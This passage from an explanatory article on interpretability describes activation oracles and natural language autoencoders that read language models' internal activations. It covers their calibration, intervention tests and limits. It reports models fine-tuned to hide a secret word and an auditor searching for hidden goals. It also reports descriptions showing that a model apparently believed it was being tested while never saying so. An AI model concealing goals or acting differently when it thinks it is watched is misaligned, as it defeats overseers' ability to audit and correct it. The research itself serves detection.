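In a harder test, models had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the prompt contained only a person's name. Oracles for three openly available models answered about 14% of questions such as "What is this person's favourite food?", up from 5% before their training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%.

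These tests matter because an oracle can appear to use an activation without doing so. Denamganaï cites work by Millicent Li and colleagues, who found that a language model could solve existing benchmarks for such tools from the conversation alone. The descriptions also often reflected the tools' own knowledge of a subject rather than that of the model under study.

### Confidence and named alternatives

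An oracle usually gives an answer even when it has little information. To tell its good answers from its bad ones, Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of getting a confidence score from four oracles, each tested on 6,000 samples of the secret word task. If a score is calibrated, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

Asking the oracle to write down its confidence was useless. One oracle output "100" almost every time. In two examples from another oracle, about a model whose secret word was "blue", one answer was right and the other wrong, but the oracle output 100% confidence for both. When the researchers instead sampled 20 answers to each question and counted how many agreed, the right answer scored 75% and the wrong one 10%.

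The best method was to give the oracle the list of 20 possible words and measure how likely it was to produce each one. This improved its answers as well as its confidence scores.

| Oracle for | Right when answering freely | Right when scoring 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

With the list, a right answer had a 92% to 96% chance of getting a higher confidence score than a wrong one. With written confidence, the chance was 40% to 53%, about what random scores would give.

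Most wrong free answers named none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote "secret" or "password" instead, or nothing. Such generic answers take probability away from the right one, and the list rules them out. In effect, the list supplies the foils, so the oracle only has to find what favours "blue" over "cloud" or "gold" rather than describe the activation in general.

This helps an auditor who already has a list of suspicions. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal can't list the possibilities, so the best guide Torrielli and colleagues found for that case is the agreement between sampled answers. All four oracles were trained the same way and tested on one kind of secret, so other oracles might behave differently.

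### Describing an activation without a question

A question can also lead an oracle towards a plausible guess. If someone asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle may base its answer on the question instead of the activation. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation without any question.

An autoencoder of this kind has two parts, both built from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

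loss = average of |h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))|²

Here h is the activation, and the squared bars measure how far the reconstruction is from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as a fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ (average squared distance between the activations and their mean)

If the average squared distance is 0.5 between the activations and their mean, and 0.15 between the reconstructions and the original activations, the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that always returned the mean, whatever the description, would score 0.

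The formula doesn't require the description to make sense to a person, and some early runs produced garbled text even as their scores improved. The researchers therefore trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 before the main training. Claude read pieces of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each one stopped. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this step alone, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

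In the main training, the verbaliser generated different descriptions and received a higher reward for those that led to a closer reconstruction. The reconstructor was trained at the same time, and a penalty discouraged the verbaliser from drifting too far from its starting style. The finished autoencoders explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. Their descriptions still began as one model's guesses about another's internal processing, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

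### Testing the descriptions by intervention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model began the second line.

To check whether the model was planning this rhyme, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When this addition was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and about half the time it rhymed successfully with "mouse" or "house" instead. Other attempts produced odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a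 cat".

The edit might have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing a plan. The experiment with odd and even numbers is better evidence on this point. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not specify them. A random edit of the same kind had less effect.

The descriptions also helped to explain a real fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. The user's message contained the word "vodka", but these mentions started before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian.

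This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The model could have learned from them to look for signs of a user's "real" language. The discovery is strong evidence for the descriptions because it didn't depend on anyone judging whether they sounded right.

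Descriptions can also mention things that the model does not write. For instance, they sometimes suggested that the model thought it was being tested. Such descriptions appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote about being tested. The researchers found more of them when they pushed the activations towards this belief, and tended to find fewer when they made the test questions more realistic. They conclude that the descriptions track the belief, but warn against reading the percentages as probabilities. On one evaluation, the model mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did, partly because the researchers had described only 50 points in each long reply.

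### False details

The descriptions often contain false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention. Broad claims about the subject were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

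A description may contain claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, and claims about the model's plans, which are harder to check. In a later evaluation of such tools, Blank and colleagues found that the surrounding text contradicted at least one claim in nearly every description. They reasoned that if most of the claims people can check are false, people should have little confidence in the rest.

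The reconstructor helps only a little in finding the false claims. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether a particular claim was true.

### Why reconstruction cannot guarantee meaning

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a person will understand a description correctly. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "mouse" wherever it now writes "rabbit", and vice versa. If the reconstructor swapped the words back before reading the description, it would produce the same activation as before. The score would not change, but a person would conclude that the model was planning to rhyme with "mouse".

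The argument works for any relabelling that keeps different texts different. Call the relabelling σ, and the step that undoes it σ⁻¹. The relabelled verbaliser applies σ to its text, and the relabelled reconstructor applies σ⁻¹ before reading it:

reconstructor(σ⁻¹(σ(verbaliser(h)))) = reconstructor(verbaliser(h))

The two steps cancel out, so any score that depends only on the final activation stays the same. Such a score cannot detect whether a reader shares the verbaliser's conventions, though the reader's understanding depends on sharing them. The "lack answer" in the experiments by Hewitt and colleagues shows that a model can attach an unexpected meaning to an ordinary English word.

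The proof does not show that real autoencoders use private codes, and some evidence suggests that the Anthropic ones mostly do not. Paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly, whereas a reconstructor that had learned to swap two English words would probably decode the French ones incorrectly. The rabbit experiment provides further evidence, because a reconstructor with swapped words would have pushed the rhyme in the wrong direction. Both tests use text that the verbaliser did not write, so they can reveal differences that the ordinary score misses.

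Descriptions can score highly and still be implausible, even without a private code. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who gave one autoencoder a warm start on implausible claims. By the end of training, it explained 0.68 of the variance, almost as much as a standard autoencoder, which explained 0.70. But a language model judge rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard autoencoder. The standard autoencoder's rate had itself fallen from 21% during the main training.

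### Identifying a conversation and rejecting a rival

Since reconstruction scores can't settle the matter, Denamganaï measured what a reader could learn from the descriptions. He used the published autoencoders for two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and about 95 real conversations for each. A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation, covering its topic, its general character, and what the user and the assistant did. It then wrote as many as eight false versions of each account, changing one or two claims in each. For example, a false version of "the user asks about trademark compliance" might replace "trademark" with "copyright".

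Another language model judged in place of a human reader. It read the autoencoder's description of one activation, taken near the end of the conversation, and picked the account that fitted best. In an easier version, the wrong options were accurate accounts of other conversations. This tests identification, meaning whether the description shows which conversation it came from. When the wrong options are nearly right, the task tests discrimination, meaning whether the description helps a reader reject them.

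The score is the share of false accounts that rank below the true one, so guessing gives 0.5. But a judge may be able to spot an edited account without any evidence. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with a description from the wrong conversation, and treated that score as the floor:

gain = (score − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

With Qwen's descriptions, the judge scored 0.615 against close rivals, and the floor was 0.563. The gain is about 12% of the distance from the floor to a perfect score (0.052 ÷ 0.437).

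Identification worked well, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen, depending on how the evidence was read. Discrimination was much worse. The next table shows the gains for Qwen against close rivals, first with the true account as written and then with a paraphrase, which removes any advantage from wording that happens to match.

| Evidence and method | True account as written | True account paraphrased |
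|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the conversation | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Judge reads the description | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Reconstructor compares the description with each account | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Linear probe reads the activation | 17.3% | 4.9% |

With Gemma's descriptions, the judge's gain was about 25%, twice its gain with Qwen's but far below its near-perfect result from reading the conversation. That result is partly due to how Denamganaï selected the rivals, keeping only those that another judge had rejected after reading the conversation. But a much simpler program that also read it had a gain of 63%, so the details missing from the descriptions were not hard to find in the conversation.

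A private code between each model's descriptions and its reconstructor does not explain the failure. Gemma's reconstructor worked about as well on Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own did. Gemma's reconstructor did have an advantage on Gemma's descriptions when the true account kept its original wording, so the two may share some conventions. Even so, both autoencoders did badly when the false accounts were close to the true one.

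Denamganaï suggests that the cause is the training objective, which doesn't require a description to rule out alternatives. The reconstructor is trained to match one activation and is never given a false description to reject. If conversations about trademarks and copyright produce similar activations, training penalises the verbaliser only slightly for writing the wrong word, and much more for getting the whole subject wrong. Its description might therefore answer "What is this about?" but not "Why trademark rather than copyright?".

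Denamganaï leaves a proof of this for later, and his own results suggest that it may be only part of the explanation. The linear probe also did badly, so one activation near the end of a conversation may not hold many of the details in an easily readable form. An activation oracle, which is trained on answering questions rather than on reconstruction, did no better than the autoencoder, with a gain of 19% for Gemma. However, he gave the oracle only the general request "Describe this text." and did not show it the accounts. Torrielli and colleagues found that oracles did much better when they could compare named alternatives, but on a different task.

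### Did the hint cause the answer?

A description of an activation is valuable only if it reveals something about the model's processing that can't be learned from the text of the conversation alone. The model computes its activations from the conversation, and the verbaliser receives only one of them, so its description can't contain more information about the conversation than the text does.

Denamganaï tested this with hints like those Chen and colleagues had used. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. It answered each question once without a hint and again with hints that pointed to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (D)". If it answered B without the hint and D with it, the hint had caused the change. For comparison, the same hint then pointed to B, the answer Qwen had already given without a hint.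 In both cases the answer matches the hint, so a reader needs the run without the hint to tell whether the hint made a difference.

The activation contained some of the answer. A linear probe could tell the two situations apart, scoring about 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its subject and the fact that the model was about to answer. Judges and other methods that used the descriptions gained at most 8%.

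The hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the comparison hints usually pointed to a right one, so a judge who knew the subject could guess correctly without learning anything about the model. When Denamganaï scored only the cases where every hint pointed to a wrong option, the descriptions still added very little.

The two tests differ in ways that may explain why this result seems to conflict with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' success in tracing the Russian replies. Fraser-Taliente's team studied a much larger model, read descriptions at many points in a text and looked for recurring themes. Denamganaï read one description per answer, at the point where a probe worked best, so the hint might have shown up elsewhere. His result is a reason not to treat a single description as a reliable answer to a specific question, but it does not rule out using many descriptions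 to form a hypothesis and then testing it in another way.

### Describing the difference between two models

Researchers can also build the contrast into the activation itself. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtract one activation from another and use the verbaliser to describe the difference. This resembles the projection that Jacovi and colleagues used to isolate what separates two possible outputs of a classifier, but it produces a description in words.

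The verbaliser had only been given whole activations, so the researchers first tested it on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". At the most informative position, the verbaliser's descriptions included the missing fourth word 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never included the subtracted word. The descriptions therefore reflect the subtraction as well as what remains.

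The researchers then compared models trained to hide a secret word with the original models. In contrastive terms, the trained model's activation is the fact and the original model's activation is the foil. Both models read the same text, so subtracting one activation from the other removes much of what they share. Descriptions of the difference recovered the secret word for most of the trained models. They often worked best at points before the user's message, where nothing in the conversation could have revealed the word. Two of the words, "book" and "song", appeared for nearly every model, so finding them was little evidence that a particular model was hiding them.

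The method was less successful at identifying broader changes. Three models had been trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. An automated auditor used the descriptions to work out what had changed, and a grader marked its answers from 1 to 5. It averaged 2.7, compared with 3.2 using an activation oracle and 3.6 using a method that needs no training. An auditor that could only ask the models questions scored 1.8. The descriptions tended to open with general remarks about genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and the auditor mistook these for the main finding.

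An autoencoder also becomes unreliable when used on a model too different from the one it was made for. The one for Qwen2.5-7B worked on lightly retrained versions of that model but failed on a version with extensive further training on computer code.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried to improve the autoencoders by training them on differences, with an extra reward for naming the secret word. For secret words not used in training, the share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9% to 36% for Qwen, but only from 6% to 10% for Gemma. They also tried penalizing descriptions that named another model's secret word, which is close to requiring that a description exclude an alternative. This brought no improvement, but they had only six models to train on. Denamganaï's proposal to reward an autoencoder for separating true accounts from close rivals would be a fuller test.
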